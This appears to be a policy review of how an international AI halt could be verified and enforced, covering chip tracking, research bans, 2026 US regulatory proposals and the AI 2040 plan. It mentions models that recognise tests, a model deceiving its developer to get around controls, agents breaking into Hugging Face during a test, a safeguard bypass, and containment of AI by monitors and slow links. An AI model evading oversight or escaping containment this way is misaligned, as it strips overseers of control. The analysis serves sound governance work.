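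MIRI's draft would make owners declare any cluster of more than 16 H100s, but satellites can reliably detect only sites more than 600 times larger. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would be well below that size. At the draft's assumed speed, it would pass the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days and reach 3 × 10^25 in a year, more than outside researchers estimate was used to train GPT-4. *An International Agreement* relies mainly on sales records and informers to find clusters that small.

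A higher cap would be easier to enforce. ControlAI and Aguirre both propose an upper limit of 10^27 FLOP, which a hidden site of 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach. But that cap permits training runs a thousand times larger than MIRI's cap does, and better algorithms would make runs of that size more dangerous every year.

The figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. The figure also holds only if nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government concealed a site, inspectors could not rule out even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They do not examine the hardest case, which is how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

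### Existing tools and missing ones

Some tools for tracking chips are nearly ready. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe ten methods that the United States could adopt within about a year to enforce its export controls. In one, a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can be no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. In another, the seller asks a customer at short notice to send back a particular chip. Avellar and Grunewald rate these two methods and visits by inspectors as highly effective, and suggest governments could try them on exports before relying on them in a treaty.

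Inspectors can be fooled even when they visit in person. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China and show inspectors non-working replicas. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the equipment runs. They also want private auditors to share the work, because the US export-control agency has a small budget and outdated technology.

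These methods mostly establish where chips are and who has them. Finding out what the chips are computing is harder. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. They include chips that count their own operations and cryptographic proof of what a training run did. Counting would require few extra circuits. One design uses 10,000 blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, about half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. But Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment. If chipmakers had started in April 2026, they would finish between late 2031 and 2034.

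Software can already recognize AI training from a chip's power use and network traffic, with 95 percent accuracy in one set of tests. At a site that runs 1,000 jobs a day, that would mean about 50 mistakes daily, and researchers have not systematically tested the software against owners who try to evade detection. Ansari argues that no chip can be completely tamper-proof against a state, so governments should, like nuclear inspectors, aim for hardware that reveals tampering.

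| Job | Works with existing tools | Needs new hardware or research | Needs new institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow new chips | Sales records, customer checks, visits, timed replies | Chips that always report their location and resist tampering | Accredited auditors and an international register |
| Find hidden chips | Satellites for large sites, spying, whistleblowers | Reliable ways to find sites below 10,000 chips | Inspectors with a right to visit at short notice |
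| Check declared chips | Cloud billing records, resident inspectors, cutting the power | Operation counters and proof of training | A technical body that rival governments trust |

Until the hardware in the third column exists, a treaty would need many inspectors at many sites.

### Checking a ban on research

Monitoring chips does not stop people from finding better algorithms, so MIRI's draft also restricts research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines 28 ways to enforce such restrictions, without settling what they should cover. The main difficulty is that many experiments are small. Researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3 with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s. Eight is half the draft's limit for undeclared clusters, so those experiments would go undetected even if the limit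 on chips were perfectly enforced.

Three things make the task easier. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI. Many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster. And most people and companies obey the law. Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, which is a large assumption, then at 10 percent of the research a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would fall to about 12 percent, so a gain that now takes one year would take ten.

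The table covers all 28 methods, with similar ones grouped together.

| Method | What it intrudes on | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Secret projects** | | |
| Protection and rewards for whistleblowers | Very little | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid |
| Spying on known suspects and searching for unknown ones | Private messages, finances and contacts | Small projects, which leave few physical traces |
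| Interviews and lie detectors | Researchers' and officials' private lives | Good liars; scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable |
| International search warrants | Homes, files and computers | Places nobody suspects |
| Sting operations | People who might join or supply a project | State projects that use only trusted staff |
| Public orders from leaders to report violations | Nothing | Anyone who ignores them |
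| **Declared organizations** | | |
| AI that reviews code and experiment records | Trade secrets, unless it reports only violations | Work kept off the company's systems; the reviewer's own mistakes |
| Resident auditors, monitored computers and secured offices | Employees' daily work | Work done elsewhere |
| Registration of research plans and review before publication | Academic freedom | Research nobody submits; results nobody foresaw |
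| Record-keeping, signed statements from staff, and training in the rules | Little | A skilled organization that lies |
| Tests for unexplained improvements in AI models | Developers' control of their models | Secret models, and models that recognize a test |
| Monitoring of chip-design software and factories | Chip companies' designs | Research on algorithms |
| **Declared chips** | | |
| Review of training code and data | Trade secrets | Training on undeclared chips; subtle improvements in data |
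| Screening of what users ask AI models and what the models answer | Users' privacy | Undeclared chips; requests the screening fails to recognize |
| Classifying what chips are doing, or letting them run only approved models | Owners' freedom to use their chips | Undeclared chips; approved models with unknown abilities |
| **Preventing the spread of dangerous tools** | | |
| Stopping companies from building or releasing AI that can do AI research, and protecting existing algorithms and data | What companies may train and publish | States that steal the models or already know the methods |

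Governments could start using whistleblower programs, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements right away. Several verification methods also have precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have worked full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members the right to demand short-notice inspections of any site in another member country, but none has ever used it, so the legal right alone is weak evidence that inspections would happen.

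Automated review of code and of AI use would probably be the best way to monitor declared organizations, because a person would need to look only when the software flagged something. But this method is not ready, and inspectors would have to confirm that the review happened every time and that nobody had manipulated the AI doing it. Most methods for checking declared chips also need a lot of development.

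Scher considers one of these, the review of training code, especially valuable. A secret team might discover a better algorithm on a few chips, but it would have to train a large model to benefit much from it. If all large clusters were supervised, reviewers could notice an unfamiliar method in the code. A team with a hidden cluster would escape this check, so a research ban has the same weakness as a compute cap.

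Automating AI research makes that weak point more serious. Interviews and whistleblower programs depend on people with knowledge of a secret project. Such a project needs both experts and chips today, but will need only chips once AI can do the research. Governments could monitor AI models more closely than people without violating anyone's rights, but only where they knew the models were running. Scher notes that whistleblower programs carry little risk of political repression, which is a good reason to start with them.

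### How governments could lose the option to halt

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes 15 ways a government could lose the ability to stop AI development, sorts them into four groups, and assesses how reversible each would be.

**Spreading hardware.** Governments could never track enough chips if too many were smuggled, sold to small buyers or stockpiled by militaries. Chip production could also spread to more countries. Barnett rates both as difficult to reverse. Owners could also learn to defeat the monitoring, but that is reversible, because governments could resort to full access to the workloads or switch the chips off. Barnett proposes finding existing stockpiles now and requiring the next generation of chips to report their location. Barnett would also steer small customers toward renting chips in large data centers, restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, and fund monitoring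 technology that can withstand attacks by a state.

**Falling compute needs.** Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by an estimated 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. The requirement would fall below MIRI's 10^24 limit in a little over four years at the slow rate, and in just over one year at the fast rate. Governments could lower the limit, but they would then have to find ever smaller clusters, and compute controls would fail if a single home computer were enough. Barnett considers this progress, along with entirely new ways of building AI, almost impossible to reverse, but considers training spread across many small sites and failed research restrictions only difficult to reverse. To counter training across many sites, governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers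 to look for suspicious data transfers.

**Dangerous models.** A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. If a company trained a catastrophically dangerous model, nobody could later prove that it had deleted every copy, so governments would have to start monitoring how people run AI. It would be worse if the company published the weights or the model could spread by itself. Barnett calls all three scenarios almost impossible to reverse. The definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that could substantially help to build a more dangerous successor, so companies could cross this line before any model threatens the public directly. To get a warning, governments could protect whistleblowers, station inspectors inside companies and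 require companies to report what their models can do.

**Politics.** As people come to depend on AI at work and in their personal lives, they may oppose any halt, and investors will have bet on continued progress. Barnett rates this dependence as difficult to reverse, along with geopolitical changes such as a war between the United States and China or the rise of more AI powers. Barnett rates company lobbying, refusal to accept inspectors and unwillingness to punish violators as reversible. The remedies are to let people keep using existing models during a halt and to begin talks with China, perhaps by exchanging the locations of large data centers.

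The remedies do not match the dangers very well. All five developments that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse involve better algorithms, new methods or dangerous models, while most of the remedies concern chips. None of the remedies would stop a company from training a dangerous model. Reporting would warn the government, but it would still need the legal power to act.

Nobody knows where the point of no return is for any of the 15, so Barnett concludes that governments should act early. A skeptic could answer that the same uncertainty would justify restrictions at any time. But the first steps are much less burdensome than a halt, and several, such as chip tracking, would also help the United States enforce its existing export controls.

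### How a halt would end

Finke reviewed eight earlier arrangements on weapons and the environment and found that none specified what success would look like. Their exit clauses deal mainly with countries that want to leave. An AI agreement needs more than that, because each year it lasts could cost its members large economic benefits.

The members would first have to agree on what the halt was for. A government that feared engineered pandemics might be satisfied once companies could reliably prevent misuse. One that feared losing control of AI would want to wait longer, and one that worried about unemployment might want a plan for its workers. Finke judges possible conditions for ending a halt mainly by whether they would reflect the real danger, whether everyone could tell that they had been met, and how much freedom they would leave each country.

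| The halt ends when... | Reflects the danger | Easy to verify | Preserves national freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium |
| Safety research and other preparations have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium |
| All members consent, with no condition set in advance | Medium | High | Low |
| Existing AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint international AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
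| A country withdraws, citing extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |

Ending a halt on a set date is simple, but the date may arrive before AI is any safer, and companies that expect it can prepare to scale up quickly. If their computing power doubled every year of a five-year halt, they could start training runs 32 times as large as before when it ended. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the combined jump would be nearly 8,000-fold. A research ban and limits on chip production would make the jump smaller. Finke also proposes raising the compute cap in stages. Releasing that much progress would take about four tenfold steps, and regulators could study the new models after each one.

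Safety evidence is a better guide to the danger, but experts do not agree on how much would be enough. Members could appoint a council of scientists, who might disagree with their governments about how much risk is acceptable. A specific test is easier to judge, but an unsafe system could also pass it more easily. Finke gives an example in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have lifted its limits too soon.

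If the members decide jointly, they do not have to write the test in advance, but each gets a veto, as the United States and China do in MIRI's draft.

Finke recommends a combination of all three. The limits would last five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing them, which the members would have to approve. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. The plan is modeled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research and led two years later to binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. An AI agreement would have to impose its limits from the start because the technology moves much faster.

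Extending the halt under Finke's plan requires agreement, so a country that wanted to resume could reject the conditions, refuse the extension and wait for the halt to expire. MIRI's draft avoids this weakness because its ban continues unless both powers agree to lift it. A cautious government would probably prefer MIRI's version, but one that was unsure about the danger would be more likely to sign Finke's.

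Countries can also leave early. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Finke would allow withdrawal with four months' notice, about the time the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken, in case a country outside the agreement began to catch up. MIRI's draft requires a year, and its notes suggest stronger barriers. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or build chips that need several countries' permission to keep running. They could also move important data centers to third countries, which could seize them if either power left the agreement. The switches and the new chips depend on further engineering. Moving data centers requires only buildings,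 but it would put some of both powers' most valuable computers on foreign soil.

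## June and July 2026: companies and their staff ask government for binding powers

Chip registers and inspectors help a government only if it has the legal power to act on the information they provide. At the start of June 2026, the United States had no federal law written to let officials stop an AI company from training or releasing a model. In the first ten days of the month, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. In the same period, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed that Congress pass a law regulating them, but neither asked for a regulator that could halt a training run.

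### An option to pause, from a company about to sell shares

On June 4, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Much of its evidence came from inside the company. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

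Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the open research problem of how a weak AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent, using about $18,000 of computing. Their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

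Favaro and Clark wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might do so before most institutions were ready. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported that they wanted companies and governments to be able to slow or briefly stop frontier development so that society and safety research could catch up. They suggested the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) named the United States and China as the countries whose companies would most need to stop together.

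Favaro and Clark asked for the ability to pause, not for a pause, although they wrote that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing". Some headlines went further than their essay, including the Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026).

Critics doubted the company's motives. Days earlier, Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, soon after investors valued it at $965 billion. Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026) reported that some observers saw the essay as a way to stir up excitement before the sale. It also noted that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it wanted rules that would slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects that description. In China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier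 Model R&D?* (2026) also commented on the timing.

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down". He said that "Elon Musk would never slow down" and put the chance of any slowdown at zero.

A joint pause would have suited Anthropic in one way, because it would have kept the companies in their current order, with Anthropic at or near the front. The offer also required little of Anthropic, since nobody expected its conditions to be met soon. But a company about to ask investors to back its growth takes some risk by saying that its whole industry should be ready to stop. Giansiracusa's other criticism is more useful because it concerns the evidence. He thought a model that writes most of a company's code is helpful but not "a great leap", and most of the figures against that view are Anthropic's own.

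### Two proposals for a federal law

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint dated June 2, proposes a compulsory test as its main new requirement. Before releasing one of the most capable models, a company would have to submit it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department that evaluates AI. CAISI would examine the model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but OpenAI wants it "not to approve or block deployments". The company would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

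On June 10, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which would give the government more power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay released with it, Amodei explained that the company had previously supported laws requiring only transparency because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. He thought Mythos Preview had settled that question by showing what a frontier model could do to computer security. He compared frontier models to airplanes and wrote that the government should block or reverse their release if they failed safety tests.

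| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | "The most capable"; no number given | Those above 10^25 FLOP, if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Which dangers? | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; progress toward recursive self-improvement | Cyberattacks; biological weapons; loss of control; automated research that makes the others worse |
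| Who tests? | The company and CAISI, with yearly audits by a private firm | The company and at least one independent evaluator; perhaps a government agency later |
| Can the government block a release? | No | Yes, under several possible designs |
| Can it stop training? | No | No |
| What happens to state laws? | Congress overrides those on the same dangers once the federal system is in place | Congress overrides them only narrowly, and only with a law at least as strict as the framework's strongest measures |

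The 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples would reach 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* proposed requiring companies to get a license before starting a training run that reaches this threshold. Anthropic's framework would let them start without getting permission. Its money test would also exempt a start-up that earned little and spent $900 million a year on research, however powerful its model was.

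Anthropic's system for blocking a model would work roughly like this:

1. The company publishes a risk report at least every six months, and a separate report whenever it releases a significantly more capable model.
2. An independent evaluator sees the unredacted reports, tests the company's best models and publishes its own opinion of the risk.
3. A government agency looks for any of four violations: missing reports, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, an evaluator who had too little time or access, or a finding that the models pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.
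4. If the agency finds a violation, it can fine the company, forbid it to deploy further models until it fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

Anthropic lists safeguards against abuse of this power that lawmakers could choose from. One would require the agency to go to court for each penalty. Another would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk, so officials could not block a model over a danger they had discovered but the company and the evaluator had both missed. Much would then depend on the evaluator. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

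The framework is also more tentative than Amodei's essay. He wrote that the government should have the power to block or deter dangerous releases, while the framework offers this as a range of options and suggests lawmakers could start with a lighter version.

Both proposals are weakest on the danger the two companies describe as most urgent, that an AI model could build its own successor. This could happen inside a company before it releases either model. OpenAI and Anthropic would both require companies to report on models they use internally. But if those reports were alarming, OpenAI's plan would leave the response to later policy, and Anthropic's listed penalties apply to deployment but not training. Amodei expected that stricter measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon", when AI might look less like an airplane and more like nuclear material, but he did not say what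 the measures would be.

Neither company included a way to carry out the pause that Favaro and Clark had described. Amodei's proposed foreign policy might make a pause harder to arrange. He wanted a coalition of democracies to share chips with its members, deny them to adversaries, and make membership attractive enough that other countries would eventually join. A government denied chips might negotiate to regain access, or it might conclude that talk of a pause was another way to keep it behind.

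OpenAI wrote that no single company should decide the pace of AI progress and wanted CAISI to give lawmakers the information to decide. It also asked for legal certainty for companies that work together on safety, which would help with the antitrust problem that GovAI's researchers raised in 2023. Its examples of such work include sharing information about threats, incidents and test methods, but not an agreement to slow down.

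Even the limited power to block releases that Anthropic proposed went well beyond what Washington was considering, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that copied what companies already did had become law. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) took a position close to Anthropic's on state law but was firmer about enforcement, wanting the government to always keep the authority to act when private evaluators failed.

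### Nobody has agreed on the measurements

Both proposals assume that somebody can measure the dangers they list. Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line markup of OpenAI's blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, that nobody can measure the most important ones. Researchers have no agreed way to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement or the risk of losing control. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods later, with the companies it will test. Khan thinks this would give the companies more lasting influence than the law itself, because whoever defines the measurement decides what counts as dangerous.

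The legal terms are also unsettled. OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although its rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability depend on the term. OpenAI would also make companies report every "critical safety incident", and Khan warns that agreeing on the wording could take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and four years later officials still had not settled how to define the attacks that companies must report.

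Khan's main worry is that Congress could override state laws before a competent testing agency exists, because overriding them can take a day and building the agency takes years. California's law on frontier AI, which is already in force, would then lose its effect and nothing would replace it. OpenAI does say that the federal framework should be in place before state laws are overridden, but Khan argues that a law can be enacted long before anyone is able to carry it out.

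The deadline rule adds to this problem. Suppose CAISI has 30 days for each test and enough staff for two tests at a time. If three companies submit models in the same week, one can release its model untested. A House draft bill would provide roughly $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expects the main difficulty to be hiring experts whom AI companies pay far more. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late, instead of letting the release go ahead automatically. Since only about five companies are at the frontier, the government could also do all the testing itself, without waiting for a private evaluation industry to develop.

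Anthropic's framework avoids some of these criticisms. It takes its definition of catastrophic risk from California law and lists four kinds of incident that a company would have to report within 15 days. One is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. But nobody knows how to measure two of the framework's four dangers, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

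Conditional pauses such as GovAI's would need the same measurements, or else a cruder trigger, such as the share of research that AI does.

### What the government did without a new law

Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could submit their most capable models for inspection. The government would have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The test did not cover biological weapons or loss of control.

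Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit did not prevent Congress from creating such a requirement or officials from using other laws.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off two models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had publicly released one of them, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The other, Claude Mythos 5, was the same model with some of its safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies had access to it. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

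The government's reason was that someone had demonstrated a way around the safeguards. It did not publish the order, its legal basis or any specific finding about national security. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Officials allowed access again in stages, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after Anthropic trained a new filter that stopped the demonstrated method.

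The administration was milder with OpenAI, asking it to delay GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied under protest and released the model in July. Perez traces the government's influence to voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 and that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined by May 2026.

The administration had therefore blocked one company's models and delayed another's within a month of disclaiming any licensing requirement. In practice, it had more power over releases than OpenAI wanted to give it, and it used that power without the safeguards Anthropic had proposed two days before the order. Anthropic's framework would have required one of the four violations, and perhaps a court's approval, before the agency could act. Under OpenAI's, CAISI would have tested Fable 5 before June 9 but could only have recommended a better filter.

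The export-control order was a poor substitute for an off switch. Export controls govern who may have access to a technology, but officials used them to block a product they were worried about for another reason. The order also gave other developers no rule to follow, because nobody outside the government knew what level of risk officials had considered too high.

### Who may order a halt, and what it reaches

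Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, examined forty documents that govern AI, including laws, international principles, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain any binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, or to make stopping possible.

| Law | Who can order or carry out the stop | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The person or company using a high-risk system; national authorities and the European Commission can order a product off the market | A running system, or a model's availability |
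| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | A running system, to prevent imminent harm to people |
| South Korea's Framework Act on AI | The science minister, after an investigation | A breach of safety duties, which can mean stopping the service |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers, providers and state agencies | A running system, after a serious incident |
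| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | The provider; regulators, in serious cases or if the provider will not correct a problem | Illegal content, then the service |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | The provider, when it finds a major security threat; regulators | The service |
| California's AI Transparency Act | The provider, by revoking a customer's license; public lawyers can sue | One customer's use of the system |

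None of these laws lets an official stop a training run. The European Commission comes closest to having a power over frontier models. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and a developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's "stop button" for high-risk systems is for the people using the system, and public authorities may not press it.

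Commitments to halt development appear only in the promises that companies made in Seoul in 2024 and in the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, none of which is legally binding. OpenAI's policy calls for a halt when a model reaches the highest danger level in hacking, until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached that level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model into isolated test environments, where development continued.

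A regulator with the power to stop a model would also have to know where to intervene. An AI agent consists of a model, which may run on one company's computers, and a program that carries out the model's instructions, often on another company's. If an official switches off the model, the program can still carry out instructions it has already received, and if the official shuts down the program, somebody can restart it elsewhere. Perez counts six places to intervene, including the chips and the electricity supply, and finds that no law in the survey covers either of those two, although MIRI's off switch and most compute caps depend on them.

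To find out how often people stop harmful AI, Perez had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents. In 972 of them, nobody stopped the system. In 632 of those, a stop would have been possible but something was missing, and in 506 of the 632 the missing element was legal authority. This supports Perez's argument for new law, but the result depends partly on a decision to count deepfakes and similar content as legal failures. Also, of the 35 highly autonomous systems among the 632 cases, 30 lacked the technical means to stop, though only six of the 30 were software agents and most of the others were vehicles or robots. For the kind of AI that worries supporters of a pause, a legal power may be of little use without better engineering.

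Two American bills went further than the laws in the table. The shutdown rule in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models still in training. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced on July 23, 2026, would let the secretary of homeland security order a developer to stop running a model after certain incidents. Two days before Lieu introduced the bill, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had stopped the attack with its own defenses, without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace the attack to its own test.

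### The staff ask for tools

On July 28, a week after that disclosure, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its only request was that the US government back an international effort to build the technical and political tools that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. By mid-September, 1,293 people had signed, and the total later reached 1,386.

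Many of the signatories were senior. The first twenty names on the letter's website include Amodei, Clark and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg; and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They also include Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines. The twenty do not include Altman, Hassabis, Musk or anyone from xAI, Microsoft or a Chinese company. Amodei is the only chief executive of a major developer among them, so the prominent supporters at OpenAI and Google were scientists and other executives without the authority to commit their companies.

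The signatories explained why they did not ask for a pause. They believed that companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, and that society might need "the option to buy time". But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world does not yet have a way to slow everyone down together. The open letter of 2023 failed because of this same prisoner's dilemma, so the employees first asked for measures that might change these incentives, such as ways to check that rivals have slowed down too.

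People who disagree about using such tools can also support a request for them. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Schulman signed for a more modest reason, to make it widely known that coordination might be necessary. Sutskever warned that pacing would work only if it was international, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

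The request asks for little, which helps explain its broad support but also makes it easy to satisfy. The signatories named no trigger, deadline, budget or agency, and did not ask for any limit on their own employers. A government could fund a few years of research on verification, as they asked, and never slow AI development. The companies could also do part of the work themselves. Schulman wrote that he would like them to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government got involved.

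## July to November 2026: AI 2040 Plan A and rules for slowing AI research

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in full as *AI 2040* on July 9, 2026, nineteen days before the employees' letter. It describes year by year how the United States and China might delay superintelligence until 2040. Its six authors, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, call the plan "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They assume that American leaders choose well, then try to forecast how China and everyone else would respond. In their previous scenario, *AI 2027*, the AI race ended in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

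Plan A would slow AI development rather than prohibit it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it is based on the view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. AI 2040 Plan A compares this approach with four alternatives, including Plan C, the fallback that Scott Alexander defended in "Against SURA", and Plan S, a near-total shutdown.

### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

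The scenario runs as follows:

- **2029.** The United States and China agree not to race. Without a deal, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030.
- **2030.** Developers stop new training runs while the two governments install monitoring equipment and negotiate rules.
- **Early 2030s.** Training resumes under a ceiling on what AI models may be able to do. Both countries raise the ceiling together.
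- **2035.** Development stops again, with AI at the level of top human experts. For about five years, these systems work on making more powerful AI safe.
- **2040.** People hand some of the most dangerous government powers to AI systems they have come to trust, and superintelligence follows.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how two governments that distrust each other could keep such a deal. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centers that both sides can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 percent, or about 300,000 chips, unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten expected that share to be about 5 percent.

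Existing companies would keep training and selling AI in the monitored data centers. The 2035 stop is set at the level of top human experts because the authors think people could still contain such AI without fully trusting it. The data centers' connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch everything the models did and report anything suspicious to people. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the safety research has to come before one is built. Alexander adds that 2040 is partly a storytelling choice, and that if the trusted AI systems said they needed until 2100, they should get that time.

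Even with this slowdown, people would experience very fast change, and Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview summary from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. A "citizen's dividend" would start in 2033 at $25,000 per person a year.

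### Public research and data centers as hostages

Plan A would make all AI research public, while MIRI's draft treaty would ban publishing much of it. Companies would have to disclose their algorithms but could keep their model weights secret, because a hidden project could use the weights directly and anyone could strip out their safeguards. Plan A expects companies to spend less on looking for discoveries they can't keep to themselves, and aims for most progress to come from bigger training runs, which inspectors can see. Dozens of companies could then catch up with the leaders.

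Openness would also let outsiders check the companies' safety claims. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, prepared a report on several companies' risks. The companies could redact whatever they had shared, so for months only a few people at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. When they could consult more of their peers, new considerations came up immediately.

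The penalty for breaking the deal is "mutually assured compute destruction". In the scenario, China builds its new data centers in Canada, and the United States builds its in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces can move to seize the Chinese sites, and China will destroy its chips before they get there. The same applies in reverse in Mongolia. Neither country could start a race with the computing power it had built up during the agreement. MIRI's notes suggest moving data centers abroad as an option, but Plan A depends on it, because both countries would keep adding chips throughout the deal.

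### What has to happen before the deal

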